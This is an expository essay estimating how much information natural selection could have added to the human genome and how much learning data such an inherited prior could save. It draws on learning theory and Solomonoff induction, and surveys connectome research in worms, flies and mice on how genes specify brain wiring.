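The geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated this rate in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He measured the information in a genome by how unlikely it would be to arise by chance. Selection adds to it by replacing a gene with a better version, and each replacement has a cost, because carriers of the old version must leave fewer offspring. Kimura called this cost the substitutional load, L, and found that the information gained per generation is proportional to it:

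information gained = L ÷ ln 2 ≈ 1.44 L bits per generation

With his estimate of 0.199 for the load, the gain is 0.29 bits per generation. Over the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period, when most of the main animal groups appeared, this adds up to about 10⁸ bits, or 12.5 megabytes, for the entire organism. In 1995 Robert Worden derived a similar limit, which he called a speed limit for evolution. He found that selection on any part of an animal's body or behaviour usually adds only a small fraction of a bit per generation, even in species that reproduce sexually.

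The physicist David MacKay came to a very different conclusion in 1999. In his model, a population can gain up to about 1 bit per generation if variety comes from mutation alone, but about √G bits if sex shuffles the parents' genes, where G is the size of the genome in bits. If many people each toss G coins, the number of heads varies by roughly √G from person to person, and the number of good gene versions varies by about as much among children who each get a random mixture. If only the better half of the children survive, the average rises by about that much in one generation. For 63 megabytes of functional DNA, √G is about 22,000 bits. At that rate selection could write the entire functional genome in about 22,500 generations, which is less than half a million years for humans. Worden objected that MacKay's model simply adds up the effects of separate genes on fitness, and that no real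 organism works this way.

Yudkowsky ran into the same dispute in 2007, when he tried to calculate how much DNA selection could protect from copying errors. In *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, he reasoned that removing each harmful mutation must eventually take one death. With about 1 bit of selection per generation and one error per 100 million letters, mammals could then maintain at most 100 million meaningful letters, or 25 megabytes. But his simulation did not reproduce the limit. Wei Dai's version suggested that selection might maintain all 3 billion letters, and Yudkowsky withdrew the calculation. The likely flaw is that one death can remove many harmful mutations at once, because individuals who carry more of them are more likely to die. The later figure of 7.5 megabytes does not depend on this argument.

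Hledík and colleagues worked out a general limit that explains much of the disagreement. They compare how evolution would turn out with selection and without it, and count the information as the difference between the two sets of probabilities. They proved that a population cannot gain more than this amount per generation:

k × N × C bits

Here N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. C is the cost of selection, which measures how unequally individuals reproduce. C is zero if all individuals have the same expected number of offspring.

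In a population of N individuals, this limit is N times higher than Kimura's and Worden's, because their calculations left out chance. A new gene version has a 1 in N chance of taking over by luck alone. If selection lets only carriers of that version reproduce, the version takes over at once, but selection gains only 1 bit per unit of cost. If selection instead gives the version a slight advantage over many generations, it can gain up to N bits for the same cost, and it can favour thousands of versions this way at once. Weak selection can also maintain more existing information per unit of cost. With one error per 100 million letters, strong selection can maintain about 70 million bits per unit of cost, close to Yudkowsky's 100 million letters, while weak selection can maintain thousands of times more.

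For humans, Hledík and colleagues take an effective population of 10,000, k = 2 and a modest cost of 0.03, so the limit is 600 bits per generation. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees some 6 million years ago, or about 300,000 generations at 20 years each. The limit for that period is therefore:

600 × 300,000 = 1.8 × 10⁸ bits, or about 22 megabytes

At Kimura's rate, the same period would give only 87,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes. Hledík and colleagues calculated that a million generations could add 75 megabytes, but thought this unlikely to have happened because some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and changing conditions may have undone earlier gains.

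Comparing the human and chimpanzee genomes gives a rough check. They differ by about 1 per cent counting only single letters that line up, and by about 5 per cent including inserted and deleted stretches. If the functional DNA also differed by 5 per cent, and half of the changes happened on the human side, about 6 million functional letters, or 1.6 megabytes, would have changed in our ancestors. That is far above Kimura's rate and well below the newer limit. The figure is probably too high, because selection removes most changes to functional DNA and some of the remaining ones had no effect. If the brain's share is 30 per cent, the middle estimate, about half a megabyte of the 1.6 would concern the brain.

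So whatever evolution added to the human brain after the split from chimpanzees probably took up very little of the genome, though the visible change was large. A human brain weighs 250 per cent more than a chimpanzee's, according to Scientific American's *Genes Expressed in Brain Evolving at a Medium Pace*. The article also reports that the biologist Chung-I Wu and colleagues found that genes active in the human brain have evolved more slowly since the split. Both facts fit the idea, proposed by Changeux and colleagues, that a few changes to growth rules enlarged an existing design. They fit less well with the idea that evolution added a large store of specifically human knowledge. They provide little evidence about the knowledge we share with other apes, which could be much older.

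### Bits, usefulness and experience

A letter that determines whether an embryo lives and a letter that changes the risk of death by 0.01 per cent each count as two bits if selection has fixed both. Maintaining the less important letter may even take as much selection as maintaining the other. A mutation that kills one carrier in 10,000 can spread to about 10,000 people before it kills anyone, so it eventually causes about one death, the same as a mutation that kills its first carrier.

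DNA letters that selection did not choose can also be useful. In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2007 post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared evolution to writing a program in which most of the code appears at random and the programmer can correct only a limited number of bits. By one measure, the finished program contains only as much information as the corrections. But nearly every bit might turn out to have a function, because the corrections relied on the random code around them. By the same reasoning, a genome could have 63 megabytes of functional DNA even if selection had supplied far less information.

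We also can't infer from the size of the genome how much experience went into it, because a bit that took hundreds of lifetimes to settle takes up no more room than one that arose by chance. With an effective population of 10,000, about 3 billion people and their forebears lived in the 300,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees. If 1.6 megabytes of functional DNA were rewritten in that time, selection gained one bit for about every 240 lives. Each of those lives included years of experience, but selection could act on it only through the number of offspring each individual left.

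## How much data a small inherited prior can save

Learning theory gives a way to estimate how much experience a few megabytes of inherited information could replace. For an ideal learner with unlimited computing power, the saving can't be much larger than the inherited information. That limit doesn't apply when computing power is limited, and a good design that takes only a few lines to describe can then save the learner millions of examples.

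### Ruling out hypotheses

Suppose an animal has to learn which berries are safe. Every berry has or lacks each of 20 features, such as red skin, and a hypothesis is a rule that sorts every possible berry into safe or unsafe. The animal tries berries and settles on a rule that fits all of them so far. A rule that is wrong about more than 5 per cent of berries has at most a 0.6 per cent chance of fitting 100 berries. But if the animal is considering billions of bad rules, some of them will probably fit by luck, so it needs more examples to rule them out.

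Blumer and colleagues (1987), in *Occam's razor*, showed that any method that quickly finds a nearly shortest hypothesis consistent with the data is also an efficient way to learn. *Occam's Razor*, a chapter in Kearns and Vazirani's textbook on learning theory, proves a version that simply counts hypotheses. With H hypotheses, this many examples are enough:

m = (1/ε) × (ln H + ln(1/δ))

Here ε is the highest error rate the learner will accept, and δ is the risk of ending up with a rule that exceeds it. A rule with an error rate above ε fits all m examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). The chance that at least one of the H rules is this bad and still fits all the examples is therefore less than H × e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

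The table applies it to the berries, with ε at 5 per cent and δ at 1 per cent.

| What the animal assumes | Hypotheses left | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 to the power of 1,048,576 | 14.5 million |
| A safe berry must have certain features and lack certain others | 3.5 billion (3²⁰) | 532 |
| The same, and only five particular features matter | 243 (3⁵) | 202 |

Without any assumptions, the animal needs about 14 times as many examples as there are different berries, so in effect it has to memorise the answer for each one. Because the formula contains the logarithm of H, each halving of the number of hypotheses saves about 14 examples at this error rate.

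Under this bound, a short instruction can save far more bits than it contains. Picking out five features from 20 takes only 14 bits but halves the number of hypotheses 24 times. The assumption in the second row fits in a sentence and halves the number of hypotheses more than a million times.

The remaining hypotheses need not be simple, either. Cosma Shalizi's *“Occam”-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) points out that the proof works because there are few short rules, and that the same argument applies to a small set of enormously long and complicated ones. An inherited prior could therefore favour an odd collection of hypotheses and still save data, provided that one of them is good, since no amount of data will help if none is.

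The bound also assumes that examples are free of errors and come independently from one unchanging source, as Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) note in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*. A child's experience meets neither condition, so the numbers are only illustrations.

### Paying for the prior over many lives

A learner can acquire a good prior from related tasks. Jonathan Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, analysed a learner that faces n such tasks, for example recognising n different people, and looks for features that help with all of them. The number of examples it needs for each task grows in proportion to:

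a + b/n

Here a is the number of examples per task the learner would need if it already had the right features, and b measures how complex the set of possible features is. If a were 100 and b were a million, a single task would take about a million examples, but 10,000 tasks would take only 200 each. Baxter also describes an experiment in which a program learned a measure of similarity between written characters from 400 Japanese characters, then used the same measure to learn 2,600 new ones.

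Baxter's earlier paper, *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning*, uses face recognition to show how large the benefit could be. A network that starts from arbitrary weights typically needs thousands of examples to recognise one person. If it already encoded which weight settings correspond to recognising some face or other, a single picture would rule out nearly all other people. A few more pictures of the person smiling, frowning or bearded would eliminate rules such as "anyone who is smiling".

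Evolution resembles this arrangement if we treat each life as a task. Earlier generations supply the data for b, and a newborn needs only the data for a. The comparison is imperfect, because Baxter's learner can use every example from every task, whereas natural selection works only from how many offspring each animal leaves.

### A ceiling for an ideal learner

The Occam bound does not limit the data saved in terms of genome size, because its learner gives all hypotheses equal weight and so gains a lot from a short hint. A learner that already gave short rules more weight would gain less. Ray Solomonoff described the extreme case of such a learner in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964).

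Solomonoff's predictor assigns prior probabilities to sequences using a universal computer, one that can run any program. A sequence's prior is the probability that the computer's output begins with that sequence when its input is a string of random coin tosses. Most such strings produce nothing useful, but a few are working programs. A given program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so sequences that a short program can produce are the most likely. To predict what comes next, the predictor discards every program whose output doesn't match the data so far and averages the predictions of the rest, weighted by their original probabilities.

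We can score a predictor by its log-loss. If it assigned probability p to the outcome that occurred, its loss is log₂(1/p) bits, which is 1 bit when p is 1/2 and about 10 bits when p is 1/1000. The loss over a sequence is the sum of the losses on each outcome.

Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short derivation of the main result. Suppose it takes ℓ bits to describe another predictor, M, to the universal computer. One string of coin tosses in 2^ℓ begins with that description, and from then on the computer behaves like M. So the universal predictor gives any sequence at least 2^(−ℓ) times the probability that M gives it. Taking logarithms:

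total loss of the universal predictor ≤ total loss of M + ℓ

This applies to the whole sequence, however long it is. If M takes 20 bits to describe, the universal predictor will be at most 20 bits behind, whether after a million words or a billion.

Now let M be a learner that starts with a human genome. Describing it takes the G bits of the genome, plus c bits for the cellular machinery that turns a genome into a brain:

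total loss without the genome ≤ total loss with the genome + G + c

M could even be an ideal learner that is given the genome in advance. So a genome can reduce an ideal learner's total prediction error over a lifetime by at most G + c bits.

Nobody has measured c. It resembles the fixed overhead of switching programming languages. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) assumes this overhead is small for any two languages without extreme built-in biases. The assumption matters because, as Young notes, a badly chosen universal computer can make the bound arbitrarily large. If c were several megabytes, it would barely change a ceiling for the whole genome but would greatly change a ceiling of 7.5 megabytes.

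A genome saves the maximum possible amount of data only if all its bits help with the predictions in question. Rathmanner and Hutter use a version of Kolmogorov complexity for this. It measures the length of the shortest program that produces a given output when the program can also consult other information. Information unrelated to the output hardly shortens the program, so instructions for building a liver will not help predict speech.

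Solomonoff later proved a similar bound on squared error. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, by Marcus Hutter, calls it the key result justifying the method for long sequences of low complexity. If the process that generates the data takes K bits to describe, the squared differences between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones add up to at most about 0.69 K on average. An inherited prior saves data by supplying some of those K bits, but it stops helping once the learner has worked out the same facts from experience.

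### The ceiling per word

A child has heard perhaps 100 million words by age 12, according to a LessWrong essay on the sample efficiency of deep learning. If we take 200 million as a round figure for adulthood and leave out c, we can divide the ceiling by that number of words. The table shows the results for the whole genome, a tenth of it, the middle estimate of the part that concerns the brain, and Yudkowsky's guess.

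| Inherited information | Bits | Ceiling per word | Average rise in the probability of the right word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 MB | 6 billion | 30 bits | a billion times |
| 75 MB | 600 million | 3 bits | 8 times |
| 14 MB | 112 million | 0.6 bits | 1.5 times |
| 7.5 MB | 60 million | 0.3 bits | 1.2 times |

No learner could use the full 30 bits per word, because even blind guessing among 50,000 words loses only 15.6 bits per word, or 390 megabytes over 200 million words. The genome holds 750 megabytes, so its size does not limit how well a newborn could be prepared for language.

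The ceiling of 0.3 bits per word is an average, so the saving could be larger early in learning. If all 60 million bits helped with the first 20 million words, which a child hears in two or three years, the saving would be 3 bits per word over that period.

Learning the genome's 60 million bits by listening could also take a long time. An ideal learner's extra loss measures how much it learns from the data on average. If we assume it learns a tenth of a bit per word about how language and the world work, it would need 600 million words, or three times what a person hears by adulthood. A richer source of information would reduce the time needed. Children also learn from what they see and touch, and if the genome's bits help predict those things too, fewer bits would have to be learned from words.

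So even at the smallest of these figures, capacity alone doesn't rule out a large inherited advantage, though it doesn't show that people have one.

The benefit of an inherited prior depends heavily on how much data the learner has. Over 10 trillion words, inheriting 60 million bits (7.5 megabytes) would save an average of 0.000006 bits per word, so an ideal learner would do almost as well without them.

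### Why a short rule can save a real learner more

The ceiling applies to a learner that tries every possible program and runs each for as long as necessary, which no real computer or brain can do. As a commenter on the LessWrong essay put it, Solomonoff's method needs little data unless what it is learning is enormously complex, but it needs infinite computing power.

Rathmanner and Hutter mention a sequence made of every 74th binary digit of π, which even a person would find very hard to recognise. The sequence is easy for an ideal learner because a short program produces it, and the learner's total loss can be at most slightly more than the program's length in bits. A real learner that never spots the pattern loses 1 bit per digit, or a million bits over a million digits. A note explaining the pattern might take a few hundred bits and would save that learner nearly all of the million.

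The inherited rule saves the real learner from having to search for the rule as well as describe it. The *Occam's Razor* chapter notes that a search of this kind, for the shortest hypothesis that fits some data, is often computationally hard, but evolution had hundreds of millions of years to look for useful rules.

People disagree about how far results about the ideal predictor apply to real learners. Solomonoff wrote in the abstract of *Algorithmic Probability: Theory and Applications* (2009) that the impossibility of computing algorithmic probability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". Young cites a thesis by Tom Sterkenburg that reached nearly the opposite view, that no computable approximation can have any of the predictor's optimal properties. The second view matters more for the genome because, without those properties, we can no longer use the length of what the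 learner inherits to derive a limit on how much data the learner saves.

### Convolution

The best-known compact prior in artificial networks is convolution, a way of wiring networks that process images. Suppose a layer has 10,000 units, one for each pixel in a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels. If every unit connects to every pixel, as in the fully connected networks that Zador describes, the layer has 100 million weights. Convolution applies two wiring rules. Each unit connects only to a small patch of pixels around its own position, say 5 by 5, and all units use the same 25 weights. The layer then works like one small detector, perhaps for an edge, that slides across the whole picture.

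The last column of the table applies the Occam bound as before, treating the layer as the whole learner and giving each weight 8 bits, or 256 possible values. The calculation ignores the edges of the picture, where some patches would be incomplete.

| Wiring | Weights to learn | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit connects to every pixel | 100 million | 11 billion |
| Each unit connects to its own patch, with its own weights | 250,000 | 28 million |
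| Each unit connects to its own patch, and all share weights | 25 | 2,900 |

Sharing weights saves data because whatever the detector learns in one place applies everywhere. A fully connected layer trained on edges only in the top left corner needs separate examples to learn to detect them in the bottom right. With shared weights, one picture provides 10,000 small examples for the same 25 weights.

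The weight-sharing rule takes perhaps 100 bytes of code, so by the universal bound it could save an ideal learner at most about 800 bits. Such a learner would soon work out that the same weights do well everywhere. Without the rule, a real network may need millions of extra pictures and may still never learn to share weights exactly, because ordinary training adjusts each weight separately.

The numbers in the table exaggerate the difference, though. The Occam bound allows for the worst rule that fits the data, and training usually finds a better one. The amount of data needed depends more on which rules training favours than on how many settings are possible. A simple count of weights can even wrongly predict which model needs more data, since larger language models generally need less to reach a given level of performance, according to the LessWrong essay.

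The essay also describes a recent experiment in which a compact prior helped a model learn language. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a language model on patterns from small grids in which each cell changes according to its neighbours, with a new random rule for each pattern. A short program with a supply of random numbers can generate unlimited patterns of this kind, and they contain no facts about the world or about words. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one that started from scratch. Training first on ten times as much web text instead of the patterns helped less. An ideal learner would have gained almost nothing from the patterns, because it could have generated them itself.

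Convolution is hard to classify as either knowledge or an ability to learn, much like the indigo bunting's method for finding north. A network with convolution cannot recognise anything before training, but it has built into it the fact that a thing looks much the same wherever it appears in view. Baxter gives a similar example, in which a first stage of processing helps with every letter by removing small shifts, rotations and changes of size from handwritten characters.

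A genome could pass on part of this prior in the same compact form. A rule that each cell connects to the cells near its own position is much like the wiring rule for Zador's grid. Exact sharing is harder for a brain, because each synapse is a separate physical object and changing one does not automatically change its counterparts elsewhere. A wiring rule can give every patch of tissue the same starting arrangement, but each patch then has to learn from its own signals.

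## How a developing brain is wired from a small set of rules

Nearly every cell in an embryo has the same DNA, and no part of it is a plan of the finished brain. The wiring comes from how each cell responds to its own history and its neighbours. Neurons become different types, grow towards their targets, attach to partners, and then adjust or lose connections as signals pass through them. These steps overlap, but the early ones set connections without signals between neurons, while the later ones depend on those signals and come close to learning.

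### From cell types to pruning

A cell's type depends on its transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. Which factors are active depends on the cell's ancestry and the chemical signals around it. In the fruit fly, about 120 stem cells on each side of the brain produce most neurons of the central brain, and each stem cell produces its neurons in a fixed order, according to *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (Schlegel, Yin and colleagues, 2024). A stem cell's descendants usually form two families of neurons, and a family's size differs by only about 3 per cent between the left and right sides of the brain.

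A few factors can specify many cell types because they work in combination. If each factor is either on or off, nine factors can distinguish 512 cells, more than the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, and 37 factors could give each of 100 billion neurons its own combination. Real neurons probably use more than the minimum because spare factors protect against errors, as Barabási and Barabási (2020) point out in *A Genetic Model of the Connectome*.

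Each neuron then grows an axon, the long fibre that carries its signals to other cells, and chemicals along the way attract or repel the axon's tip. The classic evidence comes from the neurobiologist Roger Sperry, who in the 1940s cut the optic nerves of frogs and newts and turned their eyes upside down. The nerves grew back, but the animals saw the world inverted. A frog struck downwards when food appeared above it, and never learned to correct the mistake. The fibres had returned to their old targets in the brain, even though the resulting vision misdirected the animal's movements.

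Sperry's explanation, the chemoaffinity hypothesis, was that axons and their targets carry matching chemical labels. This doesn't require a separate label for every cell, because two chemical gradients can put many thousands of axons in order. In the visual system of chicks and mice, the amount of certain proteins called ephrins rises steadily from the front of the target area to the back. Axons from different parts of the retina carry different amounts of a receptor that makes ephrins repel them. Those with the most receptor stop near the front, and those with the least grow to the back.

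Once axons reach the right area, proteins on their surfaces help determine which cells they connect to. Layer 5 of the mouse cortex contains two kinds of large excitatory neuron, one with targets outside the cerebral hemispheres and one with targets inside them. The two kinds lie mixed together, so position cannot guide an incoming axon to the right one. In *Cadherins orchestrate specific patterns of perisomatic inhibition onto distinct pyramidal cell populations*, Jézéquel, Condomitti and colleagues (2025) found that the two kinds switch on different genes, and that cadherins, a family of proteins that make cells stick together, help direct inhibitory neurons to the appropriate kind.

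A fly can make 38,016 versions of Dscam1, the best-known surface molecule, from one gene by joining alternative segments. Each neuron makes a random handful of these versions, and their main effect is to keep the neuron from tangling with itself. Branches of the same neuron carry matching versions, so they bind briefly and then repel each other, while branches of different neurons can cross because they almost never share a full set. In mammals, a group of more than 50 protocadherin genes does a similar job. The genome doesn't have to assign versions to each neuron, because random selection from enough versions almost always gives different neurons different sets.

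Together, these steps can wire working circuits without neurons signaling to one another. Lachi and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers blocked all neural activity in developing fish. As soon as activity returned, the fish could swim and respond appropriately to what they saw.

Other circuits do use activity, even before birth or before the eyes open. In a young mouse, bursts of firing spread from cell to cell in waves across the retina in the dark. Synapses tend to strengthen when the neurons on both sides are active together, a rule named after the psychologist Donald Hebb. Neighbouring cells in the retina fire in the same waves, so their axons end up on neighbouring cells in the brain, which sharpens the rough map that the gradients laid down. The two eyes produce waves at different times, which helps to separate their connections.

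This already resembles learning, except that the retina generates the data itself, much as a short program generated the patterns on which Lee and colleagues first trained their language model. The waves carry no information about the outside world, but the brain learns from them that neighbouring points on the retina belong together, which is part of what convolution builds into an artificial network. To pass this on, the genome needs instructions for making waves and a rule for changing synapses, and neither has to specify any particular connection.

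Neurons also make more connections than they keep. Some pruning follows a fixed schedule. For example, neurons in the fly's memory centre cut back their branches during metamorphosis. Other pruning depends on neural activity, as in Changeux's theory, and once the eyes are open, that includes activity caused by what the animal sees. When David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel kept one eye of young kittens closed, few neurons in the visual cortex responded to that eye afterwards. This kind of pruning is learning by any ordinary definition, because what the animal saw determined which connections survived.

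### Working back from a worm's wiring to its rules

Barabási and Barabási worked out that if the genome uses rules that connect one group of cells to another, the finished wiring should contain bicliques, which are blocks of connections in which every source neuron connects to every destination neuron. Suppose three transcription factors give eight neurons their identities, from 000 (all off) to 111 (all on). One rule might be that neurons whose first factor is off connect to neurons whose first two factors are on. Four neurons meet the first condition and two meet the second, so the rule creates a biclique of eight connections. A rule that specifies fewer factors creates a larger biclique.

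They looked for such blocks in a map of 279 of the worm's neurons and the 3,503 connections between them. They compared this map with 1,000 random networks, made by shuffling each neuron's partners while keeping its number of connections the same. The worm had 173 blocks with three sources and six destinations, while the random networks had 0.9 on average. Of the 182 block sizes in the worm, 98 were more common than expected by chance, and 94.6 per cent of all synapses belonged to at least one block of these kinds.

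The blocks explain less of the wiring than that last figure suggests. The worm has 9,431 blocks, more than twice as many as it has connections, so the blocks overlap heavily and a list of them would be longer than the list of connections it was meant to replace. The random networks also ignored the neurons' positions. Neurons whose fibres run side by side will share partners whatever their genes, and Barabási and Barabási accept that closeness may explain some of the blocks.

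Gene activity gives a more direct test, since neurons on the same side of a block should have active genes in common. Using data on 935 of the worm's 20,000 or so genes, the researchers found unusually similar gene activity among the sources of 21 per cent of the blocks and among the destinations of 38 per cent. For one block of four sources and four destinations, they identified three genes shared by each side and applied the resulting rule to the whole worm. It predicted 189 connections, of which only 31 exist. However, in 153 of the failures the two neurons never touch, so they could not have connected. Of the 36 remaining predictions, 16 were in the original block and 20 were new. The rule got 15 of those 20 right, which is good given how few of the genes the data covered.

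A follow-up takes physical contact into account from the start. In *Uncovering the genetic blueprint of the C. elegans nervous system* (2020), Kovács, Barabási and Barabási describe the wiring with a single equation:

B = X O Xᵀ

X is a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each molecular label, with 1 where the neuron has the label. O is a much smaller table that records which labels connect to which, and Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying X, O and Xᵀ gives B, the wiring between all pairs of neurons. If we know X and B, we can estimate the wiring rules in O.

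They tested the method on gap junctions, channels that join two neurons directly. Each neuron supplies half of the channel, and each half is made of proteins called innexins, so the possible labels are known in advance. Among 185 neurons at the front of the worm, 5,592 pairs touch and 601 of those have gap junctions. The method found 19 rules, such as one that joins neurons with the innexin inx-2 to neurons with inx-10 in about two thirds of cases. Experiments had already confirmed five of the 19. The 18 innexins with data form 171 possible pairs, and about four of these would pass the statistical threshold by chance, so a few of the other 14 rules are probably false.

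Earlier work had also found rules for connections in general. In *Using Expression Profiles of Caenorhabditis elegans Neurons To Identify Genes*, Baruch, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2008) accurately predicted which adjacent neurons became partners for many of the worm's neurons. Both this study and the innexin study take the neurons' positions as given. Only a third of the pairs in the innexin study touch, so whatever guides the axons into place has already excluded most possible connections before the surface molecules act.

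### Comparing flies

The worm has so few neurons that its genome could hold a complete list of their connections. A fruit fly has several hundred times as many. Schlegel and colleagues sorted the 139,255 neurons of a female fly's brain into 8,453 types and compared them with a wiring map of about half of another female's brain. They estimate that 99 per cent of the second fly's neurons have a counterpart of very similar shape in the first.

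Matching the types was harder. Researchers had divided the second fly's neurons into 5,235 types by shape, but about a third of these could not be found reliably in the first fly. Most of the missing types were probably groupings that held for that one fly but not for the species. Schlegel and colleagues therefore propose that cells form a type only if each is more similar to cells in another brain than to any other cell in its own brain.

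The definitions of neuron types seem to be settling. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, mapped the whole nervous system of a male fly, which has 166,691 neurons, and matched 96.4 per cent of its brain neurons to a type in one or both females. They revised the types of only about 4 per cent of the first female's neurons, whereas the earlier comparison had led to changes for more than 44 per cent.

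Connections between neuron types are less consistent than the types themselves. Only 53 per cent of the connections in the second female also appear in the first. The two sides of the first fly's brain, which share a genome and nearly the same experience, agree on only about 60 per cent. Most of the disagreement between the flies can therefore arise without differences in genes or experience. Some of it comes from chance in development and some from measurement error.

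The inconsistent connections are mostly weak. A connection of a single synapse has a 42 per cent chance of appearing in a given half of the other brain, while one of more than ten synapses has a more than 90 per cent chance. These stronger connections are 16 per cent of the total but contain 79 per cent of the synapses. Some strong connections are also inconsistent. One neuron in the first fly receives 34 synapses from a particular type of neuron on the right side of the brain, but none on the left and none in the second fly.

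### A cubic millimetre of mouse

In 1979 Francis Crick said that neuroscientists should not bother to ask for things like the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain, together with the firing of all its neurons. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, came close to supplying it. They recorded about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched videos, then cut the same piece of cortex into nearly 28,000 slices and photographed them with electron microscopes. The resulting map, called MICrONS, contains more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses.

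Rules based on cell type appear in this map too. *The synaptic architecture of layer 5 thick tufted excitatory neurons*, a 2025 study of the map, found that one type of large neuron in layer 5 makes most of its nearby connections to a particular group of inhibitory neuron types, which connect back to it.

But cell type is only part of the explanation. Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, studied 148 neurons and 4,811 of the neurons they connect to. As a control, they used neurons that came within 5 micrometres of the same axons but had no synapse with them. The connected pairs responded more similarly to videos than the unconnected pairs. Neurons that responded to nearby parts of the view were more likely to have fibres running close together, but this did not generally make a synapse more likely once the fibres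 were close. At that point, a synapse was more likely if both neurons responded to the same kind of visual feature.

This is roughly the pattern we would expect if guidance by gradients brought axons to the right region and activity then determined which contacts became synapses. Ding and colleagues consider it consistent with Hebb's rule, and they found a similar pattern in an artificial network of 1,000 units after training it to classify images. But the mouse was an adult, so a map of its cortex cannot show whether neurons connected because they responded alike or respond alike because they are connected. The correlation with synapse size was also very weak, at 0.03. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) reports the same preference for similar partners, but it uses 19 neurons from the same mouse, so we don't yet know from these data how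 much mice differ.

### A table of cell types

To see how much space such rules might need, suppose a brain has 5,000 cell types, about as many as surveys of gene activity have distinguished in the mouse. A table with one entry for every pair of types could record how strongly each type tends to connect to each other type. If each entry takes 4 bits, enough for 16 levels, the size is:

5,000 × 5,000 × 4 = 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes

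This is about 37 million times smaller than Zador's list of the human brain's connections. It would just fit into the part of the human genome that concerns the brain, for which the middle estimate is 14 megabytes, but it would leave little room for anything else. The fit is tighter for the fly. A full table for 8,453 types would take 36 megabytes, and the fly's entire genome, at about 180 million base pairs, can hold only 45. Since that genome must also encode the rest of the fly's body, it very probably doesn't contain such a table.

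Labels on the surfaces of cells make the description much shorter. With G kinds of molecule, the genome has to specify how much of each molecule every type carries and how strongly each pair of molecules attracts. Barabási and Beynon (2021), in *Complex Computation from Developmental Priors*, give the number of values for a network with Nᵢ sending and Nₒ receiving neurons:

G × (Nᵢ + Nₒ + G)

We can apply the same formula to types instead of neurons. The table below assumes 100 kinds of molecule.

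| How the rules describe 5,000 types | Values to specify | Size |
|---|---|---|
| An entry for every pair of types | 25 million | 12.5 MB |
| Molecules, with separate sets for sending and receiving | 1.01 million | 505 kB |
| Molecules, with one set for both | 510,000 | 255 kB |
| The same, but each molecule is simply present or absent | 510,000 | 68 kB |

These rules cannot produce most of the possible tables of 25 million entries, because two cell types with the same molecules must connect to the same partners, but evolution needed only one table that worked. The figures also leave out the information needed for transcription factors and regulatory DNA to put the right molecules on each cell type.

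Real wiring can be compressed further because most pairs of cell types do not connect. The comparison of flies covered 3,643 matched types, or about 13 million possible pairs. Only about 92,000 of these pairs have connections of more than ten synapses. Storing those connections would take about 145 kilobytes, using the formula for listing k things out of n and 4 bits for the strength of each connection. A full table for the same types would take 6.6 megabytes.

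Even a complete table would be far from a complete description of a brain. It wouldn't show how many cells of each type there are or where they are, which matters because cells have to meet before they can connect. It also wouldn't include the chemical signals that spread between neurons without synapses, or the learning rules that change connections later. And because it describes types of cells, it couldn't determine which individual cells connect.

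A table of connections between cell types doesn't specify which individual neurons connect, and this omission matters far more in a large brain than in a small one. In the fly, 59 per cent of the matched types have just one neuron on each side, so an entry in the table often nearly identifies an individual connection. If a human brain has 100 billion neurons in 5,000 types, each type has 20 million neurons on average. An entry for two such types gives only the odds that one cell connects to another, and chance, position and activity must determine which cells do.

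### Wiring by chance, and the genome as a generative model

Lachi and colleagues studied what a brain can do if its genome specifies only the probabilities of connection between cell types and each individual draws its own connections from them. The number of cell types determines how much the genome compresses the wiring. With one type for the whole network, the wiring is close to the random starting point of ordinary training, while with as many types as neurons, the genome specifies every connection separately.

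They tested the networks as newborns, with no training after the connections were drawn at random. On standard tests of recognising handwritten digits and small photographs, the networks did better than a rival model with exactly specified connections when compression was heavy, but worse when it was light. The researchers infer that random wiring may be especially useful to animals with large brains.

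They also used the networks to control simulated animals. With 128 cell types in layers of 128 units, a four-legged "ant" ran about 75 per cent as well as one with an ordinary trained network, and a two-legged "half-cheetah" about 45 per cent as well. Scores fell slowly as the number of types dropped to about 16, then collapsed below that. When the team sampled 100 networks for the ant and tested them with both normal and longer legs, performance varied widely with either body.

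A table of the odds that neurons of one type connect to neurons of another can encode a skill that works from the start, without listing every connection or requiring the individual to learn. But the networks tested were very small, and the experimenters assigned the neuron types in advance and tuned the odds with ordinary training methods, which are far more efficient than natural selection.

Mitchell and Cheney consider more generally what kind of description the genome is. Like Marcus, they reject the comparison with a blueprint, adding that a blueprint doesn't explain how to build anything. A computer program does give steps, but the comparison suggests that someone could read them off the DNA one by one. A recipe is a better comparison, because the physics of baking determines much of the result and no two cakes come out the same, but it is too vague to use in a model.

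Their alternative analogy is the variational autoencoder, an artificial neural network with two halves. The first half compresses an image, such as a picture of a horse, through a narrow middle layer into a short set of numbers called latent variables. The second half expands these numbers back into an image, and training reduces the difference between the original image and the reconstructed one. Since the middle layer is too small to store individual pictures, the network has to encode what horses have in common. Each latent variable is a range rather than an exact value, so the second half can draw different values from it each time and produce a new horse. In the analogy, evolution corresponds to the first half, DNA to the middle layer and the growing embryo to the second half.

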